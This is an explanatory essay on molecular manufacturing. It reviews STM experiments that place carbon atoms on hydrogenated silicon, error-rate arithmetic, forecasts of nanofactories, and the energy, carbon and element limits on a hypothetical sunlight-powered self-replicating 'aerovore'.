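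The molecule Barrera and colleagues used is an adamantane cage with one germanium atom. It has three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. They first used it to remove hydrogen from the pyramid. Without its cap, the carbon pair binds hydrogen about 2 eV more strongly than silicon does. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV prevents the transfer. The barrier shrinks as the surfaces approach and then disappears, so the reaction needs no heat and works even at 4.4 K. The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

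### One placement, step by step

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add carbon. They worked at 4 K on a pyramid whose top was covered with hydrogen. The atomic motions in steps 5 and 6 come from their simulations, and the rest is what they did:

1. They choose a site and remove two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses. This leaves two reactive silicon atoms facing each other across the trough between two rows.
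2. They move the tool away from the site and raise the voltage until its iodine cap comes off. A sudden change in the image confirms that the carbon pair is bare.
3. They line up the tool with the middle of the gap between the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again. Each approach is 0.05 nm deeper than the last, and they take an image after each one.
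5. When the tool is close enough, its outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the germanium and the carbon pair breaks.
6. The carbon pair, now standing on one silicon atom, tips over and bonds to the other.
7. The researchers move to an unused molecule and take a close-up image of the result.

Cowie and colleagues repeated this to place nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair on top of one already in place. In another build, they put two pairs side by side and then extended both, making two neighbouring chains with eight carbon atoms in all.

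| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives a 70 per cent chance of completing the whole sequence without a mistake.

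Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of delivering its carbon. In another, it probably pulled out a silicon atom. Eleven attempts left odd features that the researchers could neither explain nor repeat. The remaining three all produced the same unwanted carbon structure, and only when the team was extending the second pair. The tool or the new chain may have bonded to the finished chain next to it. Such bonding could be a problem when building solids, where every site has close neighbours.

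An STM cannot directly identify the atoms it shows, so the researchers had to infer what they had made. The case for the carbon pairs is strong. The images match simulations, and *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) describes making carbon pairs on silicon by a completely different method. The case for the four-carbon chains is a little weaker, because nobody had seen this structure before and the simulated image has a detail that the real one lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing detail to their microscope's limited resolution.

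The yield is also higher than simple bond energies would suggest. The team calculated that carbon bonds about 0.06 eV more strongly to germanium than to silicon, so the carbon should have a slight tendency to stay on the tool. In practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole movement gave the right result. This makes the revised result for the germanium tool on diamond easier to believe, but it also shows that designers cannot rely on a table of bond strengths.

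### Adding and removing atoms on clean silicon

Blue and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon, without a hydrogen coating to limit where the carbon could go. It delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent, and the carbon settled in three different positions. The tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so the team could aim for a particular pattern over only about five steps. Because the tool was the same, most of the improvement from 54 to 93 per cent came from preparing the surface.

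The researchers then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool never left its carbon behind. It removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K. The team removed about ten atoms with it to cut an L-shaped pit. In one case, an extra silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface. The researchers then picked it up, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

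The surface atoms sometimes rearranged while the team worked. When they took one atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind paired up across the gap. In another case, several new pairs formed while the microscope was scanning. These changes on bare silicon matched Smalley's 2001 warning that nearby atoms would take part in any reaction. The team could recognise and simulate the patterns of rearrangement, so a designer could plan for them, but each new structure might cause new ones.

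### What is still missing

These experiments answer several older objections. The tool released its load without extra "fingers", and the reactions worked in a vacuum without water or enzymes. Garfinkel complained in 1990 that Drexler never said what his tools were. Chemists have now made some and published how they perform. But a nanofactory would need much more.

The carbon experiments took place at 4 K. By the formula for thermal noise, any part shakes almost nine times as far at room temperature. Silicon removal at 77 K is a better test, but parts still shake only half as far there as at room temperature. The cold also helps keep the product stable. Cowie and colleagues saw no change in their carbon pairs over days to weeks, but at 4 K an energy barrier of just 0.015 eV would hold an atom in place for a week. That barrier is less than k_BT at room temperature. The carbon pairs are probably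 far more stable than this, because strong bonds hold them and they survived a wide range of voltages, but only a test at a higher temperature can show it.

The work is also slow. An STM image usually takes a minute or more, and the researchers take one after every approach. If placing each pair of carbon atoms took ten minutes, placing a billion atoms would take about 9,500 years. An aerovore would have to place millions of atoms a second. A factory would save time by going straight to the right depth without taking images, but it would then need another way to detect mistakes.

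Nobody has yet built a solid part. The X is one layer of separate carbon pairs, and the chains are strings of atoms attached to silicon at both ends. In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe microscope. Stacking one carbon pair on another is a first step towards such a structure, but even a diamond part a few nanometres wide would need thousands of atoms bonded in all directions. The company's papers describe building on silicon, so the problems that stopped Moriarty's work on diamond remain.

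Each tool molecule works only once. It is about 19 times as heavy as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so building a gram of carbon this way would use up 19 grams of tools. A factory would have to reload its tools, which takes further reactions, each of which can fail. Chemists make the tools in flasks by ordinary synthesis, but a replicator would have to make its own or receive them as "vitamin parts". Freitas and Merkle tried to solve this in theory by proposing 65 reaction sequences. A commenter who was running a molecular nanotechnology company wrote that many of them were wrong when people tried them in the laboratory.

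### The error budget

If each step fails with probability p, the chance that all N steps succeed is (1 − p)^N. For a 50% chance of a flawless build, p must be about 0.69/N.

| Steps | Chance of no failures at 93% per step | Failure rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 7 in 100 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 7 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 7 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | 7 in 10 billion |

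At the May 2026 success rate, ten steps in a row would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row almost never would. For an assembler that takes a billion steps to build, a 50% chance of every step succeeding would require a failure rate of about 7×10^-10 per step, roughly a hundred million times lower than the May 2026 rate.

The experiments were already so cold that thermal noise can hardly have caused the failures, so further cooling will not provide this improvement. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the hydrogen errors came from a flexible tool, imperfect aim, or hydrogen tunnelling, in which a light atom passes through an energy barrier that it could not climb over. Better tools and surfaces could reduce all of these. At room temperature, thermal noise would add more errors. To keep their rate below 7×10^-10, every wrong outcome would have to require about 21 k_BT (half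 an electronvolt) more energy than the right one. Drexler's target of 50 k_BT for positioning errors would easily be enough if the whole machine were as stiff as he assumed.

The silicon-removing tool shows how much design can help, but succeeding in all 163 attempts doesn't rule out a significant failure rate. A tool that failed 1.8 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. At that failure rate, the chance of a flawless build falls below 50 per cent after 38 steps.

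#### Checking and repair

A builder who notices a mistake can sometimes correct it. At a 93 per cent success rate, repeating the failed steps would add only about 8 per cent to the number of attempts. But to reduce the failure rate from 7 per cent to 7×10^-10, the builder would have to find and repair all but one in every hundred million mistakes.

Some repairs look practical. If the tool takes a hydrogen atom from the wrong place, another tool could put one back, and in 2017 researchers used a microscope tip to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon. The eleven unexplained failures, 3 per cent of all attempts, are harder to fix because nobody knows what to repair. If the team could fix everything else, it would have an even chance of completing about 22 steps without an error, instead of ten.

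#### Discarding faulty parts

A factory could also build small blocks, test them and throw the bad ones away. Suppose it joins 100 pieces into a block, then 100 good blocks into a larger one, and so on up to a billion pieces. If one join in 100 fails, only 37 per cent of the blocks at each level are good, and the factory has to do about 90 times as much work as a perfect one. If one join in 1,000 fails, it has to do less than 60 per cent more work. So no single step needs an error rate anywhere near as low as 7×10^-10. But the tests have to be extremely reliable, and a test that examines every atom could take longer than building the block.

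Replicators can tolerate bad copies for a similar reason. If only half of all copies worked, the population would grow by half in each copying time instead of doubling, so it would take about 70 per cent longer to double. If one copy in ten worked, doubling would take about seven times as long as with perfect copying. Replicators therefore do not need even odds of making a flawless copy. Many copies with a few misplaced atoms might also work, as proteins often do with a wrong amino acid, though a missing atom would matter more in a bearing than in a wall.

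#### Radiation damage

Radiation can break bonds even in a perfectly built machine. By Phoenix's figures, natural background radiation would destroy about one in 20 million of his factory's fabricators in each production cycle. For a single replicator that copies itself within hours, this risk is tiny compared with the risk of a misplaced atom. But a large factory will always have some broken machines, so it needs spares and a way to bypass the faulty ones. Phoenix's design has both. Outdoors, ultraviolet light is a much greater danger, which is why Freitas gave the aerovore a thick shield.

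### Forecasts and how they have aged

Supporters of molecular manufacturing have usually been too optimistic about how soon it would arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010, and reported that Drexler had given 2015 as a rough date. The Nanofactory Collaboration later published a plan with four stages: making diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling complex structures under program control, running many assembly tools in parallel, and building a nanofactory. It expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. The group never had the money it wanted, and by 2023 it had not placed a single carbon atom on diamond.

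Ben Snodin, who studied the subject at the research group Rethink Priorities, was more cautious in the estimates he published in 2022. They covered any nanoscale machinery, stiff or soft, that could make a wide range of products cheaply and quickly. He thought there was a 20 to 70 per cent chance that such machinery is possible at all. If it is possible, his median date for it was 2110. He thought the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years, and he stressed that his numbers were rough and unstable.

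Snodin knew about the Canadian project and did not think that probe microscopes were the most promising approach. But he wrote that quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for his forecast to be wrong. The results of 2025 and 2026 are so far a small surprise of this kind. Muireall had more doubts about whether such machines would be useful than about when they would arrive. Muireall thought that without very stiff parts, they would struggle to compete with flow reactors, the tubes in which chemists already run reactions continuously.

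In 2023 titotal guessed that a nanofactory would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever came. He pointed out that even placing one carbon pair had proved too hard. Three years later, CBN's researchers had placed carbon pairs hundreds of times, though on silicon instead of diamond. His estimate may still be right, because it covered the whole route to a factory, but the rate of research it assumed is out of date.

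#### Could AI speed it up?

A commenter replied to titotal that the important question was whether a million AI systems, each far cleverer than any person, could do the work in a few years, not how fast human research was moving. The commenter thought there was roughly an even chance that they would produce some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamondoid. The commenter argued that, with so many possible materials, something easier to develop would probably come first.

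titotal agreed that some replicator more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible. He disagreed about the speed. Scientists have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed, so an AI that relied on human laboratories would work at a human pace. Building an automated laboratory would itself take years. He also doubted that so many AI systems would exist soon, or that they would all cooperate. The commenter answered that people could simply carry out the AI systems' instructions, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two.

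The commenter with the nanotechnology company made a related argument about simulation. The most accurate methods take time proportional to the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation 128 times longer. Faster methods can have errors larger than the energy differences that decide a reaction. The commenter argued that no amount of thought can make up for missing measurements, just as a billion years of thinking would not tell anyone how many fingers a hidden stranger is holding up. An opponent thought that 10,000 excellent engineers with a billion years to think might have a 40 per cent chance of success without any useful experiments.

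The silicon results favour the case for experiments. The simplest calculation was wrong, by a small margin, about which bond would break, and the single pairs, the neighbouring chains and the bare surface each failed in different ways. But AI systems might need far fewer experiments than people do. When titotal wrote, AI mainly helped him with coding and paperwork.

AI systems have since become much better at research that runs on computers, where a failed attempt wastes little time and the next can start at once. Experiments with a microscope cooled with liquid helium are much slower. To show that a placement fails less than 7 times in 10 billion, researchers would need more than 4 billion attempts in a row without a failure. One microscope placing a carbon pair every ten minutes would take about 80,000 years. A thousand automated microscopes, each making one placement per second, would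 take 50 days. AI could therefore shorten the work far more by helping people build large numbers of faster instruments than by only helping them plan experiments for the microscopes they have.

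## Whether a machine could live and multiply on air and sunlight

Even a machine that placed atoms perfectly would have to feed itself to survive in the open. An aerovore would have to collect its own energy and take its carbon from air, in which only about one molecule in 2,300 is carbon dioxide. It would then have to make every part from the material it collected while it drifted, exposed to oxygen, moisture and ultraviolet light. Nobody has built any part of such a machine, but simple arithmetic is enough to check most of these requirements.

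### The energy in solid carbon

Burning carbon produces carbon dioxide, so turning the gas back into solid carbon takes at least as much energy as the burning released. Burning 12 grams of carbon releases 394 kilojoules, so the minimum is about 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, or 160 k_BT per atom. Better machinery cannot reduce this minimum, which depends only on the starting material and the product.

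Gathering carbon dioxide from air also takes energy, because the gas is so dilute. The theoretical minimum is about 8 k_BT per molecule, or 1.6 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Industrial plants that capture it from air use far more, roughly 5 to 10 megajoules per kilogram of carbon dioxide, or 18 to 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

Freitas allowed 100 megajoules per kilogram for the whole process. If a nanoscale machine captured carbon dioxide no better than an industrial plant, this would leave 30 to 50 megajoules for friction, mistakes and control, which is not obviously too little. But Freitas took the figure from Drexler, who meant it as the energy that carbon chemistry would waste as heat. The 33 megajoules stored in the product should be added, for a total of 133. The calculations below use 100, so they favour the aerovore slightly.

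### How fast sunlight lets a machine copy itself

Suppose that a machine is a sphere of radius r and density ρ, and that building it takes an energy E per kilogram. Its mass is (4/3)πr³ρ, so a copy needs (4/3)πr³ρE. The sphere casts a shadow of area πr². In sunlight of intensity I, of which it can use a share η, it collects ηIπr² watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives the copying time:

t = (4/3)Eρr/(ηI)

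The time a sunlight-powered machine needs to copy itself is proportional to its radius, because a machine ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass but catches only a hundred times as much light.

The aerovore has a radius of 275 nm. Finney gave this as the diameter, which would halve the copying time, but only a radius of 275 nm fits the mass in Freitas's paper. With a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, an energy requirement of 100 megajoules per kilogram and an efficiency of 10 per cent, the formula gives a copying time of about 12 minutes in full sun of 1,000 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre over day and night, and at that intensity copying takes 51 minutes.

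Freitas's figure of 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes, is close to this average, partly because his rounding offset his more cautious assumptions about light. The table shows how much the result changes with different inputs.

| Energy per kilogram | Share of sunlight used | Copying time in full sun | Copying time at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 MJ, the chemical minimum | 10% | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |
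| 100 MJ, as Freitas assumed | 10% | 12 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 100 MJ | 3% | 41 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 500 MJ, as in Phoenix's nanofactory | 10% | 61 minutes | 4.2 hours |

An efficiency of 10 per cent would be higher than that of plants. *Shifting the Sun*, a review of natural and artificial photosynthesis, quotes a theoretical limit of 4.6 to 6.0 per cent for higher plants and about 3 per cent for the best closed algae reactors. Another review, *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, gives 1 to 3 per cent for crops and an estimated ceiling of 12 per cent.

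But these figures count only the energy that ends up stored in the plant, whereas Freitas's 10 per cent is the energy delivered to the machinery. If 33 of every 100 megajoules delivered end up in the carbon, the aerovore stores about 3 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it. His two assumptions together therefore make it about as efficient as a good algae reactor, which is demanding but not absurd for a machine half a micron wide.

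The collector is harder to judge. Silicon solar panels turn more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, but their silicon is usually more than 100 microns thick, and an aerovore would need a film perhaps 100 nm thick. Some organic dyes absorb strongly enough to work in a film that thin, but only at certain colours. The graphite shield underneath would absorb the remaining light and turn it into heat.

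The machine would also have to stop copying at night. Sugar stores 16 megajoules per kilogram, so the machine would have to carry about six times its own mass in sugar to have enough energy for one copy.

All these times are lower limits, because they assume that the machinery can use energy as fast as it arrives. The two arms in Freitas's core could not place single atoms that quickly.

### Taking carbon from the air

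At 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a cubic metre of air contains about 0.2 grams of carbon, which is very little for a factory but plenty for an isolated particle. The complete aerovore must be almost pure carbon, with about 9 billion atoms, because a graphite shield takes up 99 per cent of its volume. Freitas listed it as 62 per cent carbon, which cannot be right for the whole machine.

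About a trillion molecules of carbon dioxide would strike the machine every second. If it kept one in a thousand, as Freitas assumes, it would collect enough carbon for a copy in about 9 seconds. If it kept them all, it would use up the nearby gas faster than more could drift in, but it would still collect enough in a small fraction of a second. Sunlight would take at least 12 minutes to supply the energy for a copy, so light limits how fast the machine can multiply. Carbon would become the limit only if the machine kept fewer than about one in 80,000 of the molecules that hit it.

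Catching carbon dioxide is still difficult, because each molecule arrives with nearly 500 of oxygen and 1,800 of nitrogen. Living things attach carbon dioxide to other molecules with an enzyme called Rubisco, which is slow and sometimes picks up oxygen instead. De Pins, Malbranke and colleagues measured versions of the enzyme from across its natural range and found none that exceeded about 30 reactions a second at 30 °C (*Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*, 2025). Their computer model extended this result to every natural version that biologists have sequenced.

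To copy itself in 12 minutes, an aerovore would have to process 12 million molecules of carbon dioxide a second. At Rubisco's top speed, this would take 400,000 reaction sites. If each site weighed as much as Rubisco's, together they would make up about a quarter of the machine's mass and would not fit on its surface in a single layer. Plants also devote a large share of their resources to this task. According to *Increasing Rubisco as a simple means to enhance photosynthesis and productivity*, Rubisco holds about 23 per cent of the nitrogen in the leaves of many common plants.

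Other enzymes are much faster. Carbonic anhydrase, which helps carbon dioxide dissolve in water, can process up to a million molecules a second. But it normally contains zinc, and it doesn't perform the energy-intensive step of removing the oxygen. An aerovore would need far fewer sites if each were this fast, but nobody has designed a site that captures carbon dioxide and passes it to a mechanical tool.

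Carbon can also run short in a dense culture. *Genome Features and Biochemical Characteristics* (Jaiswal, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a fast-growing photosynthetic bacterium that grew fastest in cultures bubbled with ordinary air. With 1 per cent carbon dioxide it grew a little more slowly but kept up exponential growth for longer, because the cells in ordinary air used up their carbon as the culture thickened.

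The same would happen to a layer of machines lying on the ground. According to *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems*, a surface can draw at most 5 to 7×10^19 molecules of carbon dioxide per square metre per second from the atmosphere. A layer of aerovores in full noon sun would need about 5×10^19, which is near that limit. A layer that used energy three times more efficiently would be limited by carbon rather than light. Machines spread through several kilometres of air would avoid this problem.

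### From exponential to linear growth

An isolated machine has all the sunlight it can catch. As the population grows, the machines start to shade each other. If M is their mass above each square metre of ground, and they are scattered at random, then

dM/dt = (ηI/E) × (1 − e^(−M/M₁))

Here M₁ is the mass at which the machines' shadows add up to the area of the ground. It equals (4/3)ρr, or 0.73 grams per square metre for the aerovore. The term in brackets is the share of light the machines catch.

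When M is much smaller than M₁, that share is proportional to M, so growth is exponential. When M is much larger, the machines already catch nearly all the light and adding more makes no difference. Growth then continues at a constant ηI/E, which comes to about 21 grams per square metre a day in average sunlight. At that rate, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before:

| Mass of machines per square metre | Time to double at 21 g a day |
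|---|---|
| 0.73 g | 51 minutes |
| 7.3 g | 8.5 hours |
| 73 g | 3.5 days |
| 730 g | 35 days |

The first row is slightly too short, because machines with that mass would still let about a third of the light through.

The air above each square metre contains about 1.8 kilograms of carbon. A layer of machines covering the sky would therefore hold only 0.04 per cent of it, and using up the rest would take about 87 days. Freitas estimated 72 days. His figure for the carbon in the air was about a third too low even for 2000, but he also assumed the machines were only 62 per cent carbon, and the two errors nearly cancel.

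Microbes go through the same change in the laboratory. In *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins*, Ungerer, Lin and colleagues (2018) grew a photosynthetic bacterium that multiplied exponentially for about half a day. The culture then became dense and gained a steady 1.1 grams per litre a day, although the lamps were as bright as before.

Turning all the carbon dioxide in the air into diamond would take about 3×10^22 joules, which the Sun delivers to Earth in a few days. The atmosphere holds about 7.6×10^16 moles of carbon dioxide, and each mole needs 394 kilojoules. Some people have argued that aerovores would be too slow to matter even with all the sunlight on Earth. One online estimate put the energy needed at about 10^26 joules, or 30 years of sunlight, which is too high by a factor of several thousand. It started from 10^20 moles of carbon dioxide, which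 is roughly the amount of all the gases in the atmosphere combined.

Aerovores would take 87 days instead because they would use only a tenth of the light and waste two-thirds of what they used. A worldwide layer of them would still collect about 12,000 terawatts. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* estimates that all the world's photosynthesis captures an average of 130 terawatts.

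### Organisms that live on air and light

We can check these copying times against biology, because many organisms already build themselves from carbon dioxide, water, light and dissolved minerals. The table's figures for bacteria that eat prepared food come from Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues (2024), *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens*. Those for green algae come from Steiner, Saini and Gates (2026), *Distinctions in photochemistry between Chlorella ohadii and Chlorella sorokiniana*. The figure for duckweed, a tiny floating plant, comes from *Comparative Transcriptomic and Physiological Profiling Reveals Species-Associated Differences Across Five Duckweed Species*. The two figures for cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that photosynthesise, come from Ungerer and Jaiswal.

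| Organism | Food | Fastest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | prepared food | under 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* | prepared food | 20 minutes |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium | light, 5% carbon dioxide | 1.5 hours |
| *Chlorella ohadii*, a green alga | light, 1.5% carbon dioxide | 1.5 hours |
| *Chlorella sorokiniana*, a green alga | light, 1.5% carbon dioxide | 1.8 hours |
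| *Synechococcus* PCC 11801, a cyanobacterium | light, ordinary air | 2.3 hours |
| Duckweed | light, ordinary air | 24–48 hours |

Organisms that make their own food take at least four times as long to double as *E. coli*. Bacteria in a rich broth get their amino acids ready made, as do the flies and rats in Forethought's comparison. The record doubling time of 9.4 minutes was for bacteria in this kind of broth, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. The speed of *E. coli* is therefore a misleading guide to how fast an aerovore could grow. The best comparison is the cyanobacterium on ordinary air, which takes three times as long to double as Freitas's machine would. It also needed water at 41 °C and a lamp about half as bright as full sun.

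Light does control growth when it is dim. Steiner and Gates's group grew *Chlorella* under a weak lamp and under one a hundred times brighter. Under the brighter lamp, *C. ohadii* doubled in 1.5 hours instead of 3.9 days, about 60 times faster. Some of the speedup may be due to air, which the researchers bubbled only through the brightly lit cultures.

In strong light, though, cells grow much more slowly than the sunlight formula allows. The cells that Jaiswal and colleagues measured were rods 2.5 microns long and 1.4 microns wide. If 30 per cent of such a cell is dry matter containing 20 megajoules per kilogram, a copy stores about 2×10^-8 joules. The cell could double in about 5 minutes if it used 10 per cent of the light that fell on it, but it takes more than 25 times as long.

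One reason is that a cell this thin lets most of the light pass through. Cells also waste much of the light they absorb when it is strong. Burnap (2015), in *Systems and Photosystems*, argues that the deeper limits on growth are the space inside the cell and the resources needed to make its proteins. Every protein that collects light takes up room that could hold a ribosome, and without enough ribosomes the cell cannot make more of either.

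An aerovore would have a similar trade-off between collectors, gas-binding sites and arms. If it fell short of its own sunlight limit by the same factor of 25, it would need about five hours to copy itself in full sun, and nearly a day at the average intensity. Freitas's figure assumes that the aerovore almost reaches the limit.

Algae can also grow more per square metre than the aerovore layer would. According to *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*, this alga produced an average of 31 grams per square metre a day outdoors over four months in 2020, with peaks above 40. The aerovore layer would produce 21 in average sunlight. The machines would collect more energy, but a gram of graphite takes more energy to make than a gram of alga.

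So an aerovore would have to do without the water and minerals that the algae got from seawater and added nutrients, but it would not need to be better than algae at turning light into material. It could in principle work above deserts, oceans and ice.

### Making every part from four elements

Freitas's aerovore contains only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON). Finney doubted that this was possible, because most large nanotechnology designs contain some heavier atoms and the construction methods in *Nanosystems* often use other elements. Whether those four elements are enough probably depends on the part.

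| Function | Possible CHON materials | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and bearings | diamond, graphite, nanotubes | nobody can yet make solid parts to an exact pattern |
| Electrical conductors | graphite, nanotubes | joining them at chosen places |
| Motors | charged carbon rotors, or rings of protein | a reliable supply of voltage or protons |
| Solar collectors | organic dyes with carbon electrodes | sunlight and oxygen destroy the dyes |
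| Controls | sliding diamond rods | friction, and the lack of a complete design |
| Catalysts and tools | carbon-based tools, organic catalysts | the best ones known contain heavier elements |

The frame, conductors and motors look possible. Graphite and some nanotubes conduct electricity well. Only two of the twenty standard amino acids in proteins contain sulphur, so a protein motor might not need sulphur.

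Tools and catalysts are the weakest part of the case. The Canadian tool that placed carbon on silicon needed its germanium atom, because a version with carbon in place of the germanium never released its load. A carbon tool might still work on diamond, which holds new carbon atoms more tightly than silicon does, but nobody has shown this in a laboratory.

Cells use metals for the hardest reactions an aerovore would need to carry out. Plants split water with a cluster of manganese and calcium atoms. The two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are joined by one of the strongest bonds in chemistry, which takes about 380 k_BT to break. Bacteria that can use nitrogen from the air rely on an enzyme that contains iron and usually molybdenum, and they use at least 16 molecules of ATP for each nitrogen molecule. Freitas calculated that an aerovore could collect its nitrogen in less than a second, but this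 doesn't include the time needed for the chemical reactions.

No known organism lives on carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone. The growth medium for *Picochlorum* in *Central transcriptional regulator controls photosynthetic growth and carbon storage* also contains magnesium, sulphur, potassium, calcium, phosphorus, iron, manganese, zinc, copper, molybdenum, cobalt and two vitamins. The quantities of most metals are tiny, but an organism that needs iron stops growing when the iron runs out, however much carbon and light it has.

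#### Collecting scarce elements

A machine might use small amounts of other elements if it could collect them. Sulphur is the easiest case, because air contains some of it as a gas. The three machine parts that Freitas examined were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur. But the working core is only 1 per cent of the aerovore's mass, and the rest is plain graphite, so the complete machine would need to be less than 0.1 per cent sulphur.

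Freitas estimated that sulphur makes up about 5 parts in 10 billion of air. If the machine kept one in every thousand sulphur-bearing molecules that hit it, it could collect enough for a copy in 20 to 50 minutes, about as long as it needs to gather the energy. The air above each square metre also holds about 6 milligrams of sulphur, several times what a layer of aerovores covering the sky would contain. The scarcity of sulphur might therefore slow an aerovore's copying without stopping it.

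Silicon and most metals are much harder to get, because they are in the air as dust. Freitas gave an average of 0.0025 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. If all of it were in grains 1 micron wide, an aerovore drifting at random would hit one about once every 20 years. The grain would weigh eight times as much as the machine, which would have to break it up and separate its elements.

Metals also react with oxygen. Aluminium forms an oxide layer a few nanometres thick within moments of exposure to air. This layer protects a saucepan, but forming it would turn much or all of a wire 10 nm wide into oxide. A machine that added aluminium atoms one at a time in damp air would produce solid aluminium oxide. Metal parts would have to stay inside a sealed, dry chamber from the moment the machine made them, so carbon is the better choice for conductors.

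### Speed and self-sufficiency

The more a replicator makes for itself, the longer it should take to copy itself. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, suggested that this trade-off between generality and speed is probably fundamental. He noted that ordinary bacteria depend on other organisms for food. He thought the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, a very slow-growing partnership of a fungus and an alga or cyanobacterium that can live on bare rock.

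The doubling times in the table fit this pattern, but they suggest the penalty can be modest. A cyanobacterium makes all its organic molecules from air, water and minerals and still doubles in a few hours, so Szabo's choice of the lichen was too pessimistic. His reasoning does apply to rock and dust, where a replicator must also extract its minerals.

Szabo also worried that trying to close the last 1 per cent of a replicator's gaps could open more of them. He thought it possible that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself, because there might be too few ways to arrange them. Using more elements would give the designer more options but would also mean more materials to collect. However, Szabo took the origin of life as a sign that many chemical systems may be able to reproduce. His argument gives no way to calculate whether a diamondoid machine could copy itself,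 but it does show that most published copying times, which are based on counts of atoms and arm movements, leave out the hardest part of the design.

Freitas considered a machine that would get around the shortage of elements by living on rock. These "gray lichens" would use silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen, and run on sunlight. If they covered all the land and used 30 per cent of the light for eight hours a day, as he assumed, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the weight of all living things. Sunlight would limit them just as it limits aerovores, and they would also have to break down rock, whose atoms are already tightly bound.

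#### Why a nanofactory would use hydrocarbons

People who can choose their feedstock have good reason to avoid carbon dioxide. The Lifeboat Foundation asked Freitas why nanofactories would use hydrocarbons, and he answered with calculations for making adamantane. The table converts his results to megajoules per kilogram.

| Source of carbon | Energy needed per kilogram of adamantane |
|---|---|
| Acetylene | releases 8 MJ |
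| Ethylene | releases 2 MJ |
| Propane | 2 MJ |
| Methane | 5 MJ |
| Carbon dioxide | 42 MJ |
| Limestone | 51 MJ |

On these figures, using carbon dioxide takes 8 times as much energy as using methane and 20 times as much as using propane. The figure of 42 megajoules looks too high, since standard measurements of the heat released in burning give about 28. That is still six times the equivalent figure for methane. Freitas's calculation also assumes a supply of hydrogen gas, and a machine that had to split water to get hydrogen would need about 14 megajoules more.

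Hydrocarbons take little energy to use because living things stored energy in them long ago. A machine that extracts carbon from carbon dioxide also has to get rid of 2.7 kilograms of oxygen for every kilogram of carbon. A machine using acetylene can put nearly every atom into the product.

So turning a nanofactory into an aerovore would take more than a change of feedstock. A nanofactory's operators supply its energy, most of it as chemical energy in the feedstock and the rest through a cable. An aerovore would need its own equipment to make feedstock from air and collect energy from sunlight, all of it small enough to be copied with the rest of the machine.

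### Surviving in open air

Ultraviolet light would damage the aerovore's unshielded light collectors. Freitas assumed 5 watts of ultraviolet per square metre and one broken bond for every hundred photons absorbed. If a light-collecting film 100 nm thick absorbed all of this light, about two bonds would break in every cubic nanometre during one 46-minute copying cycle. That volume holds roughly 100 atoms, so the film would soon stop working. However, Freitas quoted rates for different materials ranging from one photon in ten to one in ten thousand, and at the lowest rate the film could last for many cycles.

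Living collectors survive largely through repair. Steiner and colleagues describe an earlier test in which other researchers exposed two species of *Chlorella* to light nearly twice as strong as full sun and gave some cells an antibiotic that blocks the making of replacement proteins. After six hours, photosynthesis had almost stopped in the treated *C. sorokiniana* but had hardly changed in the treated *C. ohadii*, a desert species. So good design can greatly reduce the damage, but most collectors would need a repair system, which would take space, energy and time away from copying.

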